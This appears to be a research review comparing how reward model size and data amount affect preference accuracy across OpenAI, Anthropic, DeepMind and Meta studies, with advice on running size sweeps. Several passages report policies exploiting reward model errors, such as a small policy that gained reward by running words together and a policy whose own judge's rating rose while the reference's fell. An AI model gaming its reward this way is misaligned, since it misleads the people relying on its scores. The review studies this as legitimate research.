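OpenAI tuned the learning rate at each model size in the summary study, and Anthropic did not. WebGPT used one fraction of the pretraining rate for its two smaller reward models and a third of that fraction for the largest. Because the largest model's pretraining rate was also lower, the 175-billion-parameter model had a learning rate of 0.000001, a fifth of the 13-billion-parameter model's. If that was too low, WebGPT understates the value of size. But Nakano and colleagues put more effort into tuning the largest model than the smaller ones. They also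 chose when to stop training by checking validation accuracy, and all three sizes stopped after one pass. A poor learning rate could have lowered the largest model's accuracy by a point or two, but reversing WebGPT's ranking would take a loss of about 11 points. Reversing Anthropic's would take an error of nearly 7 points, which is also too large to attribute to the learning rate.

Only Anthropic used preference model pretraining (PMP), so it cannot explain why OpenAI's two studies differ. Nor does it seem to explain why Anthropic found that data mattered more than size, because the 2021 tests by Askell and colleagues imply that PMP makes size look more valuable and data less so. Without PMP, Anthropic would probably have found an even larger advantage for data.

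OpenAI's reward models started from models already trained to do the task, while Anthropic's did not. That training used over 100,000 human-written summaries in 2020 but only about 6,000 demonstrations for WebGPT. Larger models may learn more from such training, which would make size appear to matter more on summaries. This is conjecture, because none of the three studies compares how accuracy grows with size with and without the training. The training cannot be the only reason size helps on summaries, because Anthropic also saw accuracy improve sharply with size on OpenAI's summaries without first training its models to write them.

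Anthropic measured its gain from data within a single training run at a constant learning rate, whereas OpenAI used separate runs for summaries and lowered the rate during each one. Lowering the rate at the end of training often improves a model. If doing so would have helped most after few comparisons, Anthropic's early points are too low and its gain from data is too high. An error of 1.7 points in the gain between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons would be enough to make size and data equally valuable. An error that small is plausible, though nobody has shown that it happened. This problem would not affect WebGPT, where the researchers varied the proportion of the dataset used for training and found the largest gain from data of all.

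WebGPT may have found such a large gain per doubling of data because it had the fewest comparisons. If each doubling helps less than the one before, a study that stops at 16,000 comparisons should report a higher average gain than one that continues to 64,000 or 91,000. The summary study and Anthropic's, which covered similar amounts of data, report nearly the same gain per doubling, 1.1 and 1.0 points. Diminishing returns could therefore explain the different gains from data, but not why the studies found different gains from model size.

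### The comparisons themselves

The best evidence about the cause comes from Anthropic, which trained the same seven models on both its own dialogues and OpenAI's summaries. It used the same recipe for both, including preference model pretraining and the learning rate, and measured accuracy the same way. Accuracy rose fairly steadily with size on the helpfulness dialogues but changed sharply with size on the summaries. Something about the comparisons must therefore have caused the difference, though it is harder to say which property was responsible.

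The mix of writers may explain part of the size effect in OpenAI's summarisation results. About 44% of the pairs in the final training set compared a human-written summary with a model's, whereas models wrote nearly all the responses in WebGPT and Anthropic's dialogues. Pairs of human and model summaries were among the easiest to judge, with researchers agreeing on about 80% of them, against 65% when both summaries came from the same heavily trained policy. Larger reward models may be better at recognising which summary a person wrote. That ability can't help on test sets where one model wrote both summaries, and there the gain was 1.3 ± 0.4 points per doubling of model size instead of 1.8. The smaller gain fits this explanation, but the difference is also within the margin of error.

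The strength of the model that wrote the responses could also matter, as Bai and colleagues guessed for the jump on summaries. If a reward model had to be about as large as the writer to tell two responses apart, size would have made little difference in WebGPT until the reward models approached the 175 billion parameters of the model that wrote the answers. But 52-billion-parameter models wrote nearly all of Anthropic's dialogue responses, and accuracy there rose across the whole range of reward model sizes, starting far below 52 billion. The results on OpenAI's Reddit pairs are inconclusive. The gain was 5.0 points on pairs from the smaller summarizer and 2.2 on pairs from the larger one, but the difference of 2.8 has a standard error of 2.2, and the gain on pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was 4.9.

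It is also unclear how reward models of different sizes would rank if a stronger model wrote the responses. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate when both responses had high scores. One reason they give is that good responses may take more ability to tell apart, which would favour a larger reward model. Another is that good responses are rarer in the training data, which would favour collecting more comparisons.

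## How later reward models were sized

In 2022, developers chose very different sizes of reward model relative to the policy. OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. DeepMind paired a 280-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and later that year used 70 billion parameters for both. Anthropic used 52 billion for both. Where the papers explain these choices, they cite unstable training, the compute and memory required, and the risk that a policy will exploit the reward model's errors. None of them justifies a size by the accuracy gained per doubling of parameters.

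### InstructGPT's single reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. OpenAI trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three.

OpenAI also tried 175-billion-parameter reward models, which had the potential to reach a lower validation loss. But their training was less stable, which made them a poor starting point for the value function, since OpenAI initialized it with the reward model's parameters. Using 175 billion parameters for both the reward model and the value function would also have taken much more compute. In preliminary experiments, 6-billion-parameter reward models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and led to "equally strong" policies.

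That last finding matters most to anyone choosing a reward model size, but Ouyang and colleagues give no figures for it, so readers can't tell how many policies they compared or how large a difference they could have detected.

Using a single reward model also made it easier to see the effect of policy size, which the 2020 summary study could not separate from the reward model's effect.

A rough count of operations, like the one for the 2020 run, shows how much compute a larger reward model would have needed. OpenAI now made only one training pass over each batch, so for each response the policy and its original version needed the equivalent of five forward passes: one to write the response, one for the KL penalty and three for training. The reward model and value function together also needed five: one for the score, one for the value function's prediction and three to train the value function.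 So total compute was roughly proportional to the policy's parameters plus the reward model's.

| Policy | Sum with a 6B reward model | Sum with a 175B reward model | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 7.3B | 176.3B | 24 times |
| 6B | 12B | 181B | 15 times |
| 175B | 181B | 350B | 1.9 times |

A 175-billion-parameter reward model would have required a disproportionate amount of compute for the two smaller policies. For the largest policy, it would have roughly doubled the compute if training used no pretraining examples. OpenAI's final recipe also trained the policy on eight pretraining examples for every response, so the increase would have been only about 17% if each example was as long as a prompt and response together. For the largest policy, unstable training therefore looks like a better reason than compute for keeping the reward model at 6 billion parameters. Memory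 would also have been a problem, because the four networks in use during reinforcement learning would have grown from 362 billion parameters in total to 700 billion.

OpenAI also improved accuracy by changing how it batched comparisons. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million across the 33,000 training prompts before removing ties. When OpenAI shuffled these comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response could appear in up to eight separate updates. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt in the same batch stopped the overfitting and brought "much improved validation accuracy". It also took less compute, since the reward model had to process each response only once.

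The final reward model started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had already trained on public question-answering and reading datasets. Ouyang and colleagues say this choice was "mostly for historical reasons". Other starting points gave similar results.

### WebGPT's matched sizes

A few months earlier, OpenAI had used a 175-billion-parameter reward model in WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues made the reward model the same size as the policy at each of the three policy sizes. Their experiment on how many answers to sample changed the size of both models together, so it provides no evidence for making them equal.

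Two features of WebGPT probably made such a large reward model practical. First, the main systems used best-of-n selection without reinforcement learning, so they had no value function to initialise. Second, scoring an answer would have taken little compute compared with writing one, even with a reward model as large as the policy. To produce one answer, the policy could take up to 100 browsing actions, and it processed a new description of the page before each one. The reward model processed only the question, the final answer and its quotations.

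When Nakano and colleagues tested reinforcement learning separately, labelers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter policy to its starting version 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64 selection. One possible reason they give is that the reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, so reinforcement learning may have been able to exploit it more easily than best-of-n could. If so, the source of the comparisons limited the reward model's usefulness even at 175 billion parameters.

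### Two choices at DeepMind

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model that answers questions and supports each answer with a verbatim quotation from a web page. GopherCite was built from Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and its reward model was trained from a 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

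They also trained reward models with 1.4 billion parameters, and picked the best one partly by validation accuracy. But their published experiment on model size varied only the model that generated the answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model chose among up to 64 answers from each of these models, and human raters judged the chosen answers. The largest answer-generating model did best. Another experiment compared two reward models of the same design, one trained on about 4,000 additional comparisons, so it tested the effect of more data rather than model size.

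A reward model can evidently be useful to a policy 40 times its size. On a set of short factual questions, raters found a single answer from the policy both plausible and supported by its quotation 50% of the time. This rose to 80% when the reward model chose from 64 answers. On questions that needed longer explanations, the same method raised the rate from 36% to 58%. Each figure has a margin of error of 6 to 8 points at 90% confidence. These results don't show whether a larger reward model would have done better.

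One result suggests that a larger reward model might have helped. After reinforcement learning, the share of plausible answers to the explanatory questions fell as the reward model chose from more candidates. This would be expected if more candidates gave it more chances to pick an answer it had scored too highly. A reward model trained on more comparisons might also have made fewer such mistakes.

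Menick and colleagues do not explain the choice of 7 billion parameters where they describe the reward model's training. Compute is an unlikely reason, because the reward model was given only the question, answer and quotation, while the policy processed up to 4,096 tokens, including whole sections of web pages. Memory is more plausible, since reinforcement learning already needed 128 TPU machines. OpenAI's worry about the value function didn't apply, because GopherCite's value function shared its parameters with the policy. The lack of a Gopher model between 7 and 280 billion parameters may also have mattered, since the next size up was forty times larger.

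DeepMind worked around the memory problem in its next system, Sparrow, a chat assistant that could search the web and was trained to follow 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained Sparrow's policy and all its reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla. Two reward models predicted which response people would prefer, and a third estimated whether the assistant had broken a rule.

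Reinforcement learning required five models at once: the three reward models, the policy and the original model for the KL penalty. Glaese and colleagues froze the bottom 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and trained only the top 16, so all five models could share one copy of the frozen layers. If we ignore the embedding table, each layer holds one eightieth of the parameters, so the frozen layers have about 56 billion and each model's own layers have about 14 billion. The total is 56 + 5 × 14 = 126 billion parameters, compared with 350 billion for five full copies.

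Because of the shared layers, an additional 70-billion-parameter reward model took up only as much memory as a separate 14-billion-parameter model. Glaese and colleagues explain why they froze layers, but they don't say that a reward model needs 70 billion parameters. Two models can share layers only if they start from the same model, so the decision to share also determined the reward model's size. Freezing layers may have reduced accuracy somewhat, because a reward model that can adjust only its top layers has less freedom to fit the comparisons.

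Sparrow's reward modeling experiments tested the effect of different labels. Glaese and colleagues compared a classifier that takes a specific rule as input with one that judges whether a conversation broke any rule. They measured how often each ranked a conversation with a violation above one without. Guessing would score 50%, as it would for accuracy. The rule-specific classifier reached 85% and the general one 77%. Even with half the training data, the rule-specific classifier reached 81%, so more precise questions more than made up for halving the data.

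### Anthropic's case for 52 billion parameters

Anthropic argued most directly for large reward models, on the grounds that they were more robust, meaning that a policy could raise its score further before the score stopped reflecting real improvement. Bai and colleagues list the size of their preference models as one difference between their work and InstructGPT. They write that the InstructGPT team trained no preference models above 6 billion parameters, but OpenAI had trained larger ones for both InstructGPT and WebGPT. It had not used them to train the published InstructGPT policies.

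Bai and colleagues relied on their split-data test, in which they trained one preference model on each half of the comparisons, then used the first to supply rewards and the second to check the results. A policy that learns to exploit the first model's mistakes should score lower on the second, so a widening gap between the two scores is a sign of overfitting. The scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the first model gave the policy a higher average score than the second did.

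In one experiment, seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, were all trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. In a second, each policy was trained against a preference model of its own size. Seven checking models, one of each size, scored every policy. The 52-billion-parameter checking model gave low scores to policies trained against small preference models.

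A small policy would do worse than a large one in any case, so the fair comparison is between two policies of the same size, one trained against a small preference model and the other against the 52-billion-parameter one. Even this comparison is weakened because the model used to judge the policies had the same size, pretraining and design as the 52-billion-parameter preference model, and may have favored the same responses.

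The method also can't detect mistakes that both preference models learned. Crowdworkers from the same pool supplied both halves of the data, and the models had the same earlier training. If both models learned to favour fluent but wrong answers, as in Anthropic's test case about American elections, a policy could exploit that fault and the two scores would rise together. The experiments therefore probably underestimate how much a policy can exploit a preference model of any size.

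In a 2022 OpenAI study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human labelers and found that over-optimization depended on reward model size.

Accuracy alone would have been a weak reason for Anthropic to use a 52-billion-parameter reward model. By its own helpfulness formula, accuracy rises only 1 point between 13 and 52 billion parameters. Better handling of mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data was a stronger reason, but neither result necessarily decided the size. Anthropic's largest model had 52 billion parameters, and nearly all the assistants that crowdworkers talked to were that size, so using the same model for the reward was the obvious choice.

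### Llama 2 and recent reward models

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gave a new reason for matching the reward model to the chat model. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and started both from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would share its knowledge. A reward model without that knowledge might favour false statements. This is a reason to start from the same checkpoint more than to use a particular number of parameters, but a reward model that starts from the chat model's checkpoint will also be the same size.

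Touvron and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed with size, training reward models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the growing set of comparisons that Meta collected each week. Larger models were more accurate with the same data, and accuracy was still rising when collection ended. They considered reward model accuracy one of the best available indicators of the final chat model's quality. Of all these projects, Llama 2 comes closest to using an accuracy curve, drawn from Meta's own data, as a reason to build a large reward model.

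Many recent open reward models are small. Liu and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Raychev and colleagues all trained reward models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. *WorldPM* is an exception, with models of up to 72 billion. The sizes mostly follow those of the open language models that have been released. A small reward model is also more useful to other researchers, who have to run it alongside their own policy.

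Meta's argument that the reward model and chat model should start from the same model has held up better than any rule about size, and the *RewardBench 2* results on shared base models support it. The choice of starting model can also matter more than size. Even if accuracy rose with size as fast as it did for summaries in 2020, parameters would have to double about six times to match the 11-point gap that Ahrabian and colleagues found between two versions of one Llama model.

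OpenAI chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model partly because it wanted a good starting point for the value function. That reason now applies less widely, since developers who use GRPO, which has no value function, can ignore it. The leading American companies no longer publish the sizes of their reward models, so it is unclear whether they have taken advantage of this.

### How much the curves mattered

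| System | Reward model | Policy | Reason the developers give |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 760M, 13B or 175B | same size | none for matching the sizes |
| InstructGPT | 6B | 1.3B, 6B or 175B | stable training, less compute, equally strong policies, easier comparison |
| GopherCite | 7B | 280B | none given with the training details |
| Anthropic's assistant | 52B | 52B | larger preference models are more robust |
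| Sparrow | 70B, top 16 layers trained | 70B | shared layers save memory |
| Llama 2 | up to 70B | up to 70B | the reward model should know what the policy knows |

The earlier results are most likely to have influenced InstructGPT, because its developers knew them. Long Ouyang and Jeff Wu had worked on both of OpenAI's sweeps, and John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had worked on WebGPT's. Going from 6 to 175 billion parameters is 4.9 doublings. At the rate OpenAI had measured on summaries, that would add about 8.8 points of accuracy, which is a lot to give up. At the WebGPT rate, it would add only about 1.9 points, and having a reward model that trained reliably would be worth that loss. The decision to stay at 6 billion fits the WebGPT rate much better. But the InstructGPT paper mentions neither rate, so it is only a guess that the WebGPT result made the decision easier.

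The 2020 study may also have influenced InstructGPT by suggesting that 6 billion parameters were enough, since its 6.7-billion-parameter reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. InstructGPT's reward model reached a similar level. It predicted the choices of labelers whose data it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If labelers' errors were independent, however, that rate of agreement would allow an accuracy of about 84%, which would leave room for a larger reward model to improve.

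GopherCite gave up even more accuracy by this estimate. Matching the reward model to the 280-billion-parameter policy would have taken 5.3 more doublings, which would have added 9.6 points at the summary rate and about 2 at WebGPT's. If developers had relied on the summary curve, which appeared first and showed the largest gains from size, InstructGPT and GopherCite would both have had larger reward models.

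Later papers drew on the early studies for purposes other than choosing a model size. DeepMind's two teams followed OpenAI's cycle of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and improving the policy. Sparrow's raters agreed on the best of three responses only 67% of the time, so Glaese and colleagues also cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers as evidence that reward models can learn from labelers who often disagree. *WorldPM* discussed Anthropic's 2021 work as earlier research on scaling.

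The documented reasons for choosing a reward model's size are mostly practical and vary with the training method. At OpenAI, using a separate value function favoured a small, stable reward model, while at DeepMind, sharing layers made a large one feasible. Anthropic argued that larger reward models are more robust. This is the only documented argument that larger reward models work better and that does not depend on how a particular system was built, although Anthropic's accuracy curve provided some of the weaker evidence for size.

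## Running a size sweep today

The early studies' estimates of the accuracy gained per doubling of model size differ too much for a developer to rely on any of them, but measuring the gain on new comparisons now takes fairly little compute. Suppose a developer trains Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 comparisons, with three random seeds for each combination. Training compute is proportional to parameters times comparisons, so these 48 runs use as much compute as ten runs of the largest model on all the data. Trying five learning rates at each size on 16,000 comparisons, and adding a 14-billion-parameter model as a final check, brings the total to the equivalent of about 20 such runs. By the accounting used above for OpenAI's 2020 run, that is roughly a quarter of the compute for one reinforcement learning run in which the policy, reward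 model and value function each have 8 billion parameters.

### Choose a family with at least four sizes

OpenAI trained reward models of seven sizes for its summarization work and three for WebGPT, and Anthropic trained seven. With only three sizes, a developer can't tell whether a bend in the accuracy curve is real or comes from one model that trained badly.

In the Pythia reproduction of OpenAI's summary study, Huang and colleagues measured average accuracies on held-out Reddit summaries of 62.8% at 1 billion parameters, 66.9% at 2.8 billion and 68.9% at 6.9 billion. Accuracy rose 6.1 points over 2.8 doublings, or 2.2 points per doubling, a little more than OpenAI's 1.8. But the rate was 2.8 points per doubling between the two smaller models and 1.5 between the two larger ones. Either the gains were shrinking or the smallest model was unusually weak. The smallest model is somewhat suspect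 because its choices matched GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, worse than guessing, while the other two matched them 73% and 77% of the time.

The models in a sweep should also share a pretraining recipe, and models with the same brand name may not. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama reward models on the same data. Averaged across seven benchmarks, the four Qwen3 models gained about 2.3 points per doubling in size. The Llama models scored 72.3 at 1 billion parameters, 77.1 at 3 billion and 85.8 at 8 billion. That is 4.5 points per doubling, with most of the gain between 3 and 8 billion. The 8-billion-parameter model is from Llama 3.1 and the smaller two are from Llama 3.2, so the Llama slope mixes the effect of size with the difference between releases.

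Very small models widen the range of sizes with little extra compute, provided they get the same training as the rest. Without that, much else can change along with size, as it does in *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025). Pan's reward models have 150 and 400 million parameters and are encoders, which read a text in both directions instead of predicting the next word. Each model reads two responses and fills in a blank with the number of the better one. Pan trained separate specialists for chat, reasoning and safety, and tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark.

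| Reward model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M specialists | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| 400M specialists | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| 400M, one model for everything | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-SteerLM, 70B | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The 400-million-parameter specialist matched a model 175 times its size on reasoning but was 11 points behind on chat. Using specialists instead of a single model raised the score by almost 11 points at 400 million parameters, more than the 8-point gap between the two sizes of specialist. A small reward model is certainly worth trying for one narrow task. But Pan's models shouldn't be plotted on the same line as a Qwen3 sweep, because the official RewardBench test doesn't let a reward model see both responses at once. Liu and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model, which scores each response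 separately and covers every domain, reached 85.2%.

### Fix the comparisons and split them by prompt

All comparisons for the same prompt should go into the same set, whether training, development or test. The development set is for choosing settings, and the test set is for measuring the final accuracies.

OpenAI did most of this in 2020. Stiennon and colleagues removed nearly 20,000 exact duplicates from the Reddit posts and held out about 5% of the rest. They used 1,913 of the held-out posts to choose between models and excluded them from the paper's evaluations. For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues used separate sets of questions for imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2021 test on summaries was probably less strict.

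If a prompt appears in both the training and test sets, a reward model can score well partly by memorising which responses people preferred. Larger models tend to memorise more, so this overlap would probably exaggerate the benefit of size.

Tests that reuse one held-out set are not independent. Raychev and colleagues warn of this in their own study, where they used the same 1,000 pairs of stories to check their reference evaluator and the smaller models they trained to imitate it, and also took the prompts for testing their policies from those pairs. If the pairs happened to be unusual, every result would be affected.

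### Tune the learning rate at each size

In the summary study, OpenAI searched for a learning rate separately for each model and chose 0.000015 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 0.000005 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues used 0.000003 for all three Pythia models, which made their work easier to reproduce. But that is a fifth of OpenAI's rate for the smaller model and three fifths of its rate for the larger. If Pythia models do best at similar rates, the smallest one was trained furthest from its best rate, and the figure of 2.2 points per doubling overestimates the gain from size.

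Scaling the learning rate down by a fixed rule is not safe either. In Pan's search, the larger reasoning specialist did best with a lower rate than the smaller one, but the larger safety specialist did best with a rate four times higher. Every size should get the same number of trials, and if the best rate is at the end of the range, the developer should extend it. Recording failed runs is also worthwhile, since unstable training was one of OpenAI's reasons for rejecting a 175-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT.

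Training settings chosen for very large datasets may not suit smaller ones. Liu and colleagues trained their final models in batches of 10,240 pairs, which reduced compute by about 35% without changing the results. With 64,000 comparisons, batches of that size would allow only six updates per pass through the data.

### Cross the sizes with amounts of data

A sweep should train every model size on every amount of data, as in OpenAI's summarization study, with each smaller subset contained in the next larger one. Each combination needs its own run, with the learning rate lowered towards the end. Anthropic's single-run method uses less compute but may overstate the gain from more data.

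The subsets should differ in the number of prompts, not just the number of comparisons. Hou and colleagues' mathematics reward models improved more from new questions than from extra solutions to old ones, so a developer who doubles the data by adding responses to old prompts will probably underestimate how much new prompts would help.

The subsets also need the same mix of sources and the same label quality. If the largest subset includes a batch of poor labels, their effect will look like diminishing returns from adding data. Liu and colleagues found that 12 million uncurated pairs gave almost no improvement, but about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

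How people label the data can matter as much as model size. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of checking preference pairs by hand. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points. It rose by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to that request needed, and by 3.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. The 2.8-point gap between the worst and best methods is larger than the Qwen3 models' gain from doubling in size. A size sweep can't measure the effect of labeling methods because it keeps the labels fixed.

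### Repeat the seeds

Each accuracy should be averaged over the seeds. OpenAI's summary study used the best seed instead, but the best score is partly due to luck.

The Pythia results suggest that three or four seeds are enough to measure overall accuracy. Across four seeds, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the smallest model, 0.3 for the middle one and 0.4 for the largest. If OpenAI's models varied as little, keeping the best runs changed its measured accuracy gain by less than 0.05 points per doubling, even if the largest model had ten seeds and the smallest only three. The variation reached 3 points on small groups of test pairs, so a developer who cares about one kind of prompt needs more seeds or more test pairs of that kind.

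### Test every model on the same pairs

Testing every model size on the same pairs reduces sampling error, but the choice of pairs also matters a lot, because increasing model size improves accuracy much more on some pairs than on others.

Huang and colleagues break down their Pythia models' accuracy by the labeler's rating on OpenAI's nine-point scale. They took a rating of 1 to mean very low confidence, so the high accuracy on those pairs surprised them. But the accuracies fit Stiennon and colleagues' description of the scale, which runs from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. On that scale, 1 and 9 should both be strong preferences, and ratings near 5 should be close calls.

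| Labeler's rating | 1B | 6.9B | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3% | 79.5% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 66.9% | 71.8% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 63.5% | 67.4% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 58.0% | 58.9% | 0.3 |
| 6 | 56.3% | 58.1% | 0.6 |
| 7 | 56.8% | 65.5% | 3.1 |
| 8 | 60.9% | 70.4% | 3.4 |
| 9 | 69.4% | 76.5% | 2.5 |

On close calls, a model almost seven times larger was only 1 or 2 points more accurate. Label noise hides some of the improvement on these pairs, but this is still evidence against the idea that larger models improve mainly on close calls. The same reward models could show almost no gain from size on a test set made up mostly of close calls.

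The effect of model size also varied between OpenAI's batches of labels. In one batch, the 1-billion-parameter model scored at chance and the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 65.3%. In another, the smaller model scored higher, 77.1% to 74.5%. The effect also varies between public benchmarks. Liu and colleagues' Qwen3 models gained 1.4 points per doubling in size on a benchmark of human preferences and 4.5 points on *RewardBench 2*. A developer should therefore choose the test pairs before training anything and take most of them from the kind of policy the reward model will score.

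Each result needs to be stored with its prompt. Raychev and colleagues did not have prompt identifiers in their saved comparisons, so they computed their intervals as if comparisons that share a prompt were independent.

### Fit both gains, with intervals

The next step is to fit the log-linear formula to the accuracies, with its interaction term if possible. OpenAI and Anthropic published their gains without confidence intervals, which made small differences between studies look more meaningful than they were.

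An interval for the gain per doubling has to reflect both the variation between seeds and how far the results fall from the fitted line. For the Pythia models, seed variation alone gives about 2.2 ± 0.2 points per doubling. With only three results, fitting the line's height and slope leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter around it, and an ordinary 95% interval based on that scatter runs from −2.3 to 6.7 points. For the four Qwen3 models trained by Liu and colleagues, the same method gives 1.3 to 3.2.

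A crossed design does much better. If each average accuracy in the 16 combinations of size and data described at the start differs from the fitted surface by about 0.5 points, both gains would have margins of about 0.2 points per doubling, easily small enough to distinguish OpenAI's 1.8 from Anthropic's 0.5. The margin on the interaction would also be nearly 0.2, so the sweep would miss an interaction of −0.1, the value used in the earlier budget example.

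Those margins assume independent errors, but the errors aren't quite independent when the models share test pairs and training data. A bootstrap accounts for the shared test pairs. The developer randomly draws as many test prompts as the original set contains, with replacement, then refits the formula, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the fitted values is the interval. Drawing the seeds at random in each round also accounts for variation between training runs.

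The same procedure gives an interval for the exchange rate between parameters and comparisons. This rate is much less certain than either gain because errors in the two gains can compound. If the gains were 1.8 ± 0.2 and 1.1 ± 0.24, the exchange rate could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 5.0.

### Hold out the largest size

The developer should predict the largest model's test accuracy from the smaller models' results before looking at it. OpenAI and Anthropic fitted their formulas to all their models, so they had no held-out model to check the formulas against. This check is easy to apply to the later studies.

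| Family | Sizes used for the line | Largest size | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Reddit summaries | 1B, 2.8B | 6.9B | 70.5 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3, seven benchmarks | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B | 8B | 80.5 | 79.3 |
| Llama, seven benchmarks | 1B, 3B | 8B | 81.4 | 85.8 |

The predictions were 1.6 points too high for Pythia, 1.2 too high for Qwen3 and 4.4 too low for Llama, even though the longest step between sizes was only 1.4 doublings. The Llama error probably comes from the change of release. The other two errors suggest that gains shrink as models grow, and extending the line by several doublings would make the error larger.

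If the measured accuracy falls outside the prediction interval, the developer shouldn't use the average gain to justify an even larger model. The gain between the two largest sizes is a better guide, though a noisy one.

### Train a policy

Accuracy on a fixed set of responses doesn't measure what happens when a policy learns to write the responses that a reward model overrates. So the last step is to train the same policy against at least two of the reward models, keep everything else the same, and ask people to compare the results.

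A size sweep has to change only the reward model. Huang and colleagues, like OpenAI in 2020, matched the size of the reward model to that of the policy. Two of their 1-billion-parameter policies earned high rewards by running words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred these policies' summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Since the reward models were also small, the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would have prevented this.

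The policy should also be the size the developer plans to use. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved a 9-billion-parameter policy's average reasoning score by 4.4% and a 200-billion-parameter policy's by only 1.9%. Best-of-n tests take less compute, but with the same reward models they considerably overestimated how much the policies would gain from training.

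Raychev and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a more accurate reward model is not always more useful. Their judges were Qwen3 reward models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which read two stories and wrote a verdict on which was better. Each policy wrote two stories for a prompt, a judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on about 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, rated the policies and supplied the labels for training the judges. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

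Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate, but judges that answered directly usually trained the better policy. The lead averaged 126 Elo points with each policy at its peak, which means the reference would rate the better policy's story higher about 67% of the time. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause.

The same thing happened between versions of a single 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one. In another run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 late in training, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 502. A developer watching only the judge's rating would have thought the policy was still improving.

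Larger judges tended to train better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. In a descriptive fit, each doubling of judge size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points for judges that answered directly and 116 for those that reasoned. These gains correspond to the reference preferring the improved policy's stories 69% and 66% of the time. The fit used six coefficients to describe 16 training runs, with no repeated seeds, and took the five best-rated snapshots from each run. The gains were uneven from one judge size to the next, and with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 14-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced a policy rated 51 points lower than the 8-billion-parameter one did.

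People might not agree with the reference's ratings. The reference is a Qwen3 model that answers directly, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as the judges that did best. Raychev and colleagues had a different Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories, and it chose the story from the directly answering judges' policies 42 times, which is too close to half to be conclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of one of these policies began with the same line.

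Human comparisons would give a more trustworthy answer, and it doesn't take many to detect a large effect. If doubling the reward model's size led people to prefer the new policy's responses 66% of the time, 100 comparisons would be enough to show it clearly. Measuring a smaller preference to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 comparisons, or 67 hours at WebGPT's ten minutes each.
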